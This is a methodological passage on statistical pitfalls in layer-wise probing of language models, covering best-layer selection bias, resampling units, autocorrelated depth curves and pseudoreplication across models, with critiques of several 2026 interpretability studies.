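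In the earlier analysis, Robbani searched 1,024 attention heads for ones where the distances between demographic groups matched the distances between their survey answers. Shuffling the groups' labels 2,000 times, with each shuffle applied to all heads, showed how high the best correlation can be by chance. Its 95th percentile was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of description. The best of 1,024 heads can therefore easily reach a correlation of 0.40 by chance, although the same value would look convincing for a head chosen in advance.

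### The best layer

Reporting the highest test accuracy of any layer overstates how well that layer does. Suppose all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 0.75 and a standard error of 0.031. If their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 0.81. Correlation between the errors reduces this bias because the scores differ less from one another, but with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of layers, the highest score would still average about 0.77.

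The remedy is to choose the layer on validation items and score it once on the test items. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the difference this makes. They probed six models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, along with randomly initialised copies, on three datasets. That gives 36 combinations, and for each they computed a penalty:

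$$\pi = \max_\ell M_\ell^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat\ell}^{\text{test}}, \qquad \hat\ell = \arg\max_\ell M_\ell^{\text{val}}$$

$\hat\ell$ is the layer with the best validation score, so the penalty is how much higher the reported peak would have been if they had chosen the layer on the test data. It averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case. The averages by dataset, calculated from their individual results, differ a lot:

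| Dataset | Test recordings (5 seconds each) | Average penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a (imagined movement) | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 (imagined movement) | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The penalty is largest where the test set is smallest. APAVA's 159 recordings also come from only four people, so there is much less independent information than the count suggests. The best layer may also genuinely differ between the people in the validation and test sets. (The bias in *Character Information in Language Models* was at most 0.019.)

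The penalty of 0.034 combines two errors. The highest test score tends to be above the true accuracy of the best layer, and the validation data can pick a layer that is worse than the best one. The inflation from the first error alone is therefore probably smaller than 0.034. The validation-selected score is still the right one to report, because it is an unbiased estimate for the layer the researcher would use.

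Choosing a layer on test data can also predetermine a conclusion. Many studies test whether an intermediate layer beats the final one, but if the final layer is among the candidates, the layer with the highest test score cannot score below it. In Jeon and colleagues' results, the layer chosen this way scores higher than the final layer in 33 of the 36 combinations and ties with it in the other three.

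When the layer was selected on validation data, it scored more than 0.01 below the final layer in 9 of the combinations where selection on test data had favoured an intermediate layer. For LuMamba on APAVA, the selected layer went from 0.006 above the final layer to 0.139 below it. Five of the nine deficits are smaller than 0.02, so they are better described as "no clear difference" than as an advantage for the final layer. In 11 combinations, an intermediate layer was still more than 0.01 ahead.

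The largest surviving advantage was 0.202, on Lee2019, for the model that Jeon and colleagues built themselves. An untrained copy of that model had an advantage of 0.183, so the peak is real but comes mostly from the architecture rather than from training.

### Where the peak lies

A peak's location needs an interval, and so does its height. The researcher can resample the test items, keeping each item's scores at all layers together, and report how often each layer has the highest accuracy. On the invented curve, layers 11 and 12 tie with 178 correct statements out of 200, and layer 9 has 172. If the probes at layers 9 and 11 disagree on 14 statements, with one right and the other wrong, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 statements. The gap of 6 statements is then only 1.6 standard errors, so the peak could plausibly be at layer 9.

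Such an interval is approximate because each resampled curve adds new noise to the noise already in the original. When two distant layers are almost tied, a list of the layers that often have the highest accuracy in the resampled curves is more informative than a single range. Lu treats peak intervals as descriptive because they do not account for the selection of the peak.

The resampling has to involve the items. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to detect errors in the title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a publication's identifier) of the citations it generates. They report narrow intervals for most of the peaks, such as layers 44 to 46 for authors and layer 2 alone for the year.

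The paper describes the intervals as based on 10,000 resamples, with random noise of standard deviation 0.001 added to break ties, and doesn't mention resampling citations. This noise is too small to stand in for sampling error. For example, an AUROC of 0.93 measured on 350 correct and 350 wrong citations has a standard error of about 0.01, ten times as large. The intervals therefore show which layers are nearly tied on this test set, but they don't show where the peak would be on another.

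A valid version would resample topics. Chen and colleagues generated citations on 50 computer-science topics and put all citations on a topic in either the training set or the test set, which leaves ten topics for testing. They also requested citations on each topic in eight styles and three list lengths, so the same publications probably recur many times. An interval based on ten topics could be wide, especially for the venue, whose AUROC hardly changes with depth.

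### Trends and correlations across layers

Depth curves change gradually, so neighbouring points are largely redundant. If one curve is high at layer 20, it is probably also high at layers 21 and 22. If an unrelated curve happens to be high at the same layers, a correlation test treats that single coincidence as three independent observations.

For two long, unrelated curves without a trend, a standard approximation gives the number of independent points that would produce equally variable correlations:

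$$L_{\text{corr}} \approx L\,\frac{1 - r_1 r_2}{1 + r_1 r_2}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two curves' autocorrelations, which the formula assumes fall off geometrically with distance. If both are 0.8, then 32 layers are equivalent to about 7 independent points. (The effective number of layers for an average is different, because it depends on the correlation between sampling errors.) With 32 independent points, a correlation beyond ±0.35 is significant at the 5% level. With the equivalent of 7, roughly a third of unrelated pairs of curves would exceed that threshold. The approximation is crude for so few layers, but the problem is large.

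Any two curves that rise at every layer have a rank correlation of 1, whatever they measure. A rank correlation can also be misleading for a single curve. On the invented curve, the Spearman correlation between layer number and accuracy is 0.72, with $p$ of about 0.002 if the 16 layers are treated as independent. A reader would conclude that accuracy increases with depth, although it falls from 0.89 to 0.72 over the last few layers.

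#### Trends in the citation study

Chen and colleagues used Spearman correlations between layer number and AUROC to argue that the fields follow different paths through the network:

| Field | Spearman correlation with depth | Reported $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| DOI | +0.763 | 0.0000004 |
| Authors | +0.600 | 0.0003 |
| Title | +0.554 | 0.001 |
| Venue | +0.371 | 0.037 |
| Year | −0.516 | 0.003 |

The model has 64 layers, but these $p$-values match the standard formula for 32 independent points. The reported peak layers are all even, so the tests probably used every second layer. Skipping layers reduces the correlation between neighbouring points but doesn't make them independent.

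The DOI has the smallest $p$-value, even though Chen and colleagues describe its AUROC as fluctuating narrowly around 0.878. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of a change, so a tiny but consistent drift can produce a very small $p$-value. The AUROC for authors changes more, from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46, but its $p$-value is larger.

To compare the fields' trends, they used Fisher's z-test, whose statistic for two correlations is

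$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}\rho_1 - \operatorname{artanh}\rho_2}{\sqrt{2/(n-3)}}$$

With $n = 32$, this reproduces their $p$ of 0.793 for title against authors. The test assumes that the points within each curve are independent and that the two curves come from independent samples. Here, both curves come from the same layers of one model and from citations on the same topics.

Their final test shuffled the field labels across individual (layer, AUROC) pairs. None of 10,000 shuffles made the five trends differ as much as they do in the unshuffled data. But a shuffled "DOI" curve mixes points from five fields, so its AUROC jumps between their levels from layer to layer. The test therefore compares smooth real curves with jagged shuffled ones, and smoothness alone can produce large correlations with depth.

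The change in AUROC across layers may well differ between fields. The AUROC for the year falls from 0.830 at layer 2 to 0.790 at layer 62, while the AUROC for authors rises by a similar amount from its low point. The reported $p$-values don't measure the uncertainty in this difference between fields. A direct test would choose an early and a late window of layers in advance and calculate the change in average AUROC between them for each field. Resampling topics, with all fields and layers for each topic kept together, would then give an interval for each change and for the difference between two fields.

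#### Controlling for depth in the steering study

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compares two depth curves. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the hidden state to change the model's output. Billa wanted to predict the layers where steering works using the logit lens. This method applies the model's own output step to an intermediate hidden state and reads off the predicted token. It requires no training, so its accuracy is not probe accuracy, but the statistical problem is the same.

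The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five families of prompts, such as arithmetic and geography. At each layer, Billa recorded how often the logit lens gave the right token and how much steering raised the probability of a chosen target token. Across layers, the Spearman correlation between these two measures was between 0.72 and 0.87 in every family.

Both quantities increase with depth, so Billa calculated a partial correlation controlling for layer number:

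$$r_{xy\cdot\ell} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{x\ell}\,r_{y\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{x\ell}^2)(1-r_{y\ell}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is logit-lens accuracy, $y$ is the steering effect and $\ell$ is the layer number. The formula is equivalent to fitting $x$ and $y$ each with a straight line in $\ell$ and correlating the residuals. Pooling five families and 26 layers gave 130 pairs and a partial correlation of 0.507, with a reported $p$ below $10^{-9}$.

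A second test shuffled the steering effects between layers within each family, and none of 10,000 shuffles matched the original pooled correlation of 0.777. Billa acknowledges that shuffling doesn't preserve autocorrelation, but argues that the partial correlation addresses that concern directly. It doesn't, because it removes only a linear trend and leaves any other smooth pattern in place.

In the arithmetic results, for example, logit-lens accuracy is zero from layer 0 to layer 19, rises to 0.686 at layer 23 and falls to 0.573 at the last layer. After subtracting the best-fitting straight line, the residuals are positive for the first eight layers, negative for the next fourteen and positive for the last four. The autocorrelation is 0.84 both before and after the line is subtracted.

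If the remainders of the steering effects are equally smooth, the approximation above reduces the 130 pairs to the equivalent of about 22 independent pairs. A partial correlation of 0.507 would then have a $p$ of around 0.02. Even this value assumes that the five families are independent, but they come from the same model and their logit-lens accuracies all stay at zero until late in the network. Any other quantity that stays near zero and rises late would also have a positive partial correlation with these accuracies.

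A better control would keep every curve whole and change only which accuracy curve is paired with which steering curve. If logit-lens accuracy predicts where steering works for a particular family, the arithmetic accuracy curve should match the arithmetic steering curve better than it matches the geography steering curve. With five families there are 120 ways to pair the two sets of curves, so the smallest possible $p$ is 1/120, or 0.008.

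Billa's broader claim has stronger support elsewhere in the paper. In 24 other families of prompts with two possible answers each, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with Spearman correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Each family contributes one point, so layers aren't treated as replicates. Part of the correlation comes from families where both values are close to zero. Among families with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, and at least 0.84 in the others.

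### Wording the result

A results section could report a probe for true city statements as follows, using invented numbers for a 32-layer model:

> In this model, probe accuracy averaged 0.85 over layers 13 to 25, a range fixed in advance. The 95% interval was 0.81 to 0.89, calculated by resampling cities while keeping each statement's scores at all layers together. The highest accuracy at any layer was above chance after correction for testing all 32 layers ($p = 0.001$, from 999 shuffles, each applied to every layer). The layer chosen on validation data scored 0.88 on the test data.

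A summary such as "accuracy was significantly above chance in 24 of 32 layers" sounds like 24 independent confirmations, although all the layers share the same test statements. The count also doesn't show how accurate the probes were, and a larger test set could raise it without any change in the model.

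## Comparing formed regions across models and concepts

A precisely estimated onset in one model is weak evidence about language models in general, because another model might have a different onset. To support a general claim, a researcher has to repeat the analysis on several models and count each model as one observation.

### How separate the models are

Models from one family usually share an architecture, a tokenizer and much of their training data, so five sizes of one family are less informative than five models from different developers. The 24 onsets in the Qwen2.5 study come from five models of one family. A base model and its instruction-tuned version are even more alike than two sizes of one family, because tuning starts from the base model's weights.

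The similarity between a base model and its tuned version is useful for studying the effects of tuning. Researchers can subtract the base model's score from the tuned model's, which removes much of what the two share, and treat each pair as one observation.

### One summary per model

The simplest valid analysis has three steps:

1. Fix the level, the persistence rule and any window in advance, and use the same ones for every model.
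2. Reduce each model's depth curves to one number, such as an onset in relative depth or an average accuracy over a fixed window. If there are several concepts, average over them.
3. Test these numbers, with one per model.

A model that never reaches the level has no onset, but leaving it out would bias the comparison towards models where the concept is easy to decode. Ranking it later than every model with an onset keeps it in the comparison, and the median onset is still meaningful if most models have an onset.

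Suppose truth has an earlier onset than sentiment in all five models tested. If either order were equally likely, the probability that all five would agree, in one direction or the other, is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

With five models, a two-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, however many layers, concepts or test items each model has, so it can't reach 0.05. With six models, the p-value is 0.031 if the difference has the same sign in all of them. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also ranks the differences by size, has the same minimum with five models.

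A t-test can give a much smaller $p$-value, about 0.002 if the five differences in accuracy are 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. But the test assumes that these differences come from a normal distribution, and five values are too few to check that. With so few models, it is best to report all five differences and limit the claim to those models.

### Hierarchical models

Averaging over concepts hides how much they differ. A hierarchical model keeps one score $y_{mc}$ for each model $m$ and concept $c$, and splits it into parts:

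$$y_{mc} = \mu + a_m + b_c + \epsilon_{mc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far the model is above or below it, $b_c$ does the same for the concept, and $\epsilon_{mc}$ is the remainder. If their standard deviations are $\tau_a$, $\tau_b$ and $\sigma$, the average over $M$ models and $C$ concepts has a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\tau_a^2}{M} + \frac{\tau_b^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma^2}{MC}$$

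Suppose all three standard deviations are 0.05, with 5 models and 20 concepts. The standard error is then 0.025, whereas treating the 100 scores as independent would give 0.009. Doubling the number of concepts lowers the standard error only to 0.024, but doubling the number of models lowers it to 0.020.

The formula assumes that every model has the same concepts. If each model had its own, the concepts would be nested within models and $b_c$ would become part of the remainder. Layers are always nested within models, since layer 12 of one model is not the same as layer 12 of another. A researcher can include a separate score for each layer, but a basic hierarchical model would treat the layers' remaining errors as independent. Averaging the scores over a fixed window of layers first avoids this assumption.

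A hierarchical model still estimates the standard deviation between language models imprecisely when there are few of them. With five, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

### What relative depth equates

In relative depth, layer 6 of a 24-layer model is at the same position as layer 20 of an 80-layer model, because both are a quarter of the way through. One layer of the smaller model counts as just over three layers of the larger one.

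Comparing models by relative depth is reasonable if deeper models spread the same process over more layers. But some steps may take a fixed number of layers. If a 24-layer model and an 80-layer model both needed six layers to combine a city with its country, the onset would be at 25% of depth in the smaller model and 7.5% in the larger. Judging by relative depth alone, a researcher would conclude that the larger model forms the concept earlier. Reporting both the layer number and the relative depth lets readers see which is more stable across models.

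Wolfram and Schein found that layers in one model tend to match layers at a similar relative depth in other models, which is the best evidence here for comparing models by relative depth. They studied 24 models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each architecture, and the stretching may be uneven. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at 31% and 48% of depth, shared seven of the ice-climbing text's ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model, at 94% and 95%, shared six. Other layers may match better than these, but the example suggests that a difference of ten points of depth between two models may not mean much.

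Relative depth also depends on how the layers are numbered. If the first layer is layer 0, dividing the layer number by the number of layers puts the last layer at 0.92 in a 12-layer model and 0.99 in an 80-layer one. Dividing by the number of layers minus one puts it at 1 in both.

### Twenty-nine models and 493 trials

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared two places to erase a concept from a model. One was the peak of a Concept Allocation Zone, a stretch of layers around a peak in the separation between two classes. The other was the first layer after the zone, or the last layer of the model if the zone ended there. Erasing means removing the part of the hidden state that lies along the concept's direction:

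$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from one class average to the other. The better place was the one that left less separation at the model's final layer. If a concept had several zones, Henry erased it at all of them at once.

With 17 concepts and 29 base models there were 493 trials, and the later layer won 341 of them, or 69%. The results for individual models vary enormously:

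| Model | Layers | Concepts for which the later layer won (out of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 1 |
| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 1 |
| GPT-2-large | 36 | 17 |
| GPT-2-XL | 48 | 17 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6 |

If every trial were an independent draw with a 69% chance of success, a model would win all 17 about once in 500 times. At least four of the 29 models won all 17. The trials within a model are clearly correlated, so the 493 trials provide much less evidence than 493 independent trials would.

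The first version of the paper included a test over individual trials with a $p$ of $3 \times 10^{-17}$. Henry dropped it from the second version as pseudoreplication. The remaining test uses each model's share of wins, and its one-sided $p$ fell as the collection grew:

| Models | $p$ |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.15 |
| 23 | 0.010 |
| 29 | 0.0013 |

The four models with 17 wins in the table above are all among the seven that Henry added to the first 16. Repeating the test after each expansion also raises the chance of a false positive, although a p-value of 0.0013 remains significant after correcting for three tests.

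The 29 models come from eight families. The later layer won most trials in 21 of the models, which gives a two-sided $p$ of 0.024 on a sign test. When each family's trials are pooled, the later layer won more than half in six of the eight families, and the same test gives a $p$ of 0.29. Counting families is probably too strict, because models of different sizes in the same family can evidently behave very differently. The two smaller GPT-2 models have 1 win each and the two larger ones have 17. Still, the evidence for a general tendency is weaker than the $p$ of 0.0013 suggests.

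#### A difference between architectures that disappeared

Henry had also reported, from 23 models, that the later layer's advantage depended on the type of attention. The later layer did better in most trials in 11 of 13 models with standard multi-head attention, but in only 2 of 7 with grouped-query attention, a variant that uses less memory ($p = 0.022$). With 29 models, the counts were 13 of 17 and 6 of 9 ($p = 0.46$), and Henry withdrew the claim.

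New models account for only part of the change. The result reversed for three of the original models when Henry measured them again, and nobody can now reconstruct why. In Pythia-160M, the share of wins fell from 59% to 29% with the same number of text pairs. A model's summary can therefore vary between runs, and Henry has no estimate of how much.

The comparison was also weaker than the number of models suggests. The models with standard attention all came from three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT), and those with grouped-query attention all came from three others (Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral). With three families per group, a permutation test over families would give a two-sided $p$ of 0.10 even if the two groups separated perfectly.

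#### What the later layer's advantage means

A comparison that uses the right unit can still be misinterpreted. Henry proposed that erasing a concept works better at the layer after the zone than at the peak because the concept's direction has stopped rotating by then. But that layer is usually deeper than the peak, so erasure there may also work better because the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept before the final measurement.

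An early control seemed to rule this out, because the layer after the zone beat another layer at a similar depth in 94.5% of trials. But the control erased the concept at one layer, while the main method erased it at 2.6 layers on average. When Henry used one control layer per zone, the advantage fell to 263 of 493 trials (53%), with a model-level $p$ of 0.46. Henry now attributes the original result mostly to depth. The trials also measure the effect of an intervention, so they don't show that a probe would be more accurate at the later layer.

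### When the region rule decides the result

*The Concept Allocation Zone* tested whether concepts form in the same order in different models, for example whether negation always comes before credibility. Henry ranked seven concepts by the depth of their dominant zone in each model, then correlated each model's ranking with the average ranking across all models. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

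| Analysis | Models | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 26 | 0.473 |
| Version 2, zone with the highest score | 29 | 0.05 |
| Version 2, zone with the tallest peak | 29 | 0.43 |

In version 1, all 26 correlations were positive and $p$ was $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, the smallest value that a one-sided test on 26 models can give. The result did not reproduce in the main analysis of version 2, where 17 correlations were positive and 12 negative ($p = 0.54$). They ranged from −0.71 to 0.62, and random orderings of seven concepts would produce a similar range. Henry withdrew the claim and acknowledges that the published description isn't detailed enough to reconstruct exactly how the version 1 figure was calculated.

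The two results from version 2 use the same data and differ only in which zone counts as dominant when a concept has more than one. The score combines a peak's prominence with the zone's width and other properties, so the tallest peak doesn't always have the highest score. In GPT-2-XL, negation has two zones with almost equal scores, 0.44 at layer 13 and 0.41 at layer 19. A small change in either score could move negation from 27% to 40% of depth. Negation would still come first in that model, because the next concept is at layer 21, but the same jump would change the ranking wherever another concept lay in between.

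Henry treats 0.05 as the main result because the score is the framework's official definition of dominance, and reports 0.43 alongside it. This is better practice than choosing the more favourable figure, but the data can't settle whether concepts form in a consistent order until there is an independent reason to prefer one definition. Henry later found a median of 0.404 in an analysis of 17 concepts and 28 models, but that analysis used the tallest peak, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

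A test across models can't detect this kind of problem, because it measures how much the result varies between models under one rule. If the rule shifts every model's result in the same direction, the $p$-value stays small. The only check is to repeat the whole analysis under each reasonable rule.

The choice of zone also reversed the trend with model size. Henry measured the average relative depth of the layer after a concept's zone in the Pythia family. Using each concept's shallowest zone, this depth fell from 0.63 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.41 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Using the highest-scoring zone, it rose from 0.73 to 0.87. Either result alone could have supported a confident claim about how scale affects concept formation.

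A model's ranking will correlate slightly with an average ranking that includes it, even when no two models agree. With 26 unrelated rankings, the rank correlation would be roughly 0.1. Leaving each model out of the average it is compared with prevents this.

When a probe accuracy curve has two regions above the level, researchers can report both or fix a rule in advance, such as taking the first sustained crossing.

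### Comparing kinds of concept

Comparing two specific concepts, such as truth and sentiment, requires several models. Comparing kinds of concept, such as abstract and concrete ones, also requires several concepts of each kind, because any two concepts differ in many ways besides abstraction.

Henry predicted that more abstract concepts would have wider zones. A first test used six concepts in 22 models, and Henry classed it as exploratory because six concepts are too few. A later test used 17 concepts in 45 models and gave a rank correlation of 0.307 between abstraction and width ($p = 3.7 \times 10^{-18}$).

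That $p$-value treats all 765 combinations as independent. They share models and concepts, so Henry doesn't rely on it and points to the size and direction of the correlation instead. Each concept has one abstraction rank, so testing more models doesn't add to the 17 ranks. The 45 models also include nine instruction-tuned ones.

A correlation of 0.307 across 17 independent points would have a $p$ of about 0.23. A proper test would first average each concept's width over the models, which would remove some noise and probably raise the correlation. The correlation would need to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level.

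Two other problems would remain even then. Henry assigned the abstraction ranks personally instead of using an external measure, such as published concreteness ratings, as originally planned. Also, because the zones together cover the whole network, a concept with fewer zones has wider ones on average, so the correlation may reflect how many peaks the detector finds rather than how long a concept takes to form.

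### Replication

Both papers are preprints by a single author. Henry writes that independent replication would be stronger evidence, and has released the data and code. Before building on these results, it would be worth looking for replications and checking that they are independent. For instance, a companion paper by Henry uses 442 of the 493 trials in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, from 26 of the same 29 models, so its similar result (the later layer won 304 trials, or 68.8%, compared with 69.2%) is not an independent replication.

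A replication should use new texts as well as new models. All 29 models read the same passages, so a flaw in the passages can affect every model, and adding models won't reveal it. For one concept, the unauthorised transfer of data, Henry found that about 72% of the text pairs were labelled the wrong way round. For three other concepts, many of the supposedly neutral passages expressed the opposite of the concept instead of leaving it out. Language models wrote all the passages. Henry has specified a test with human-written passages but has not yet run it.
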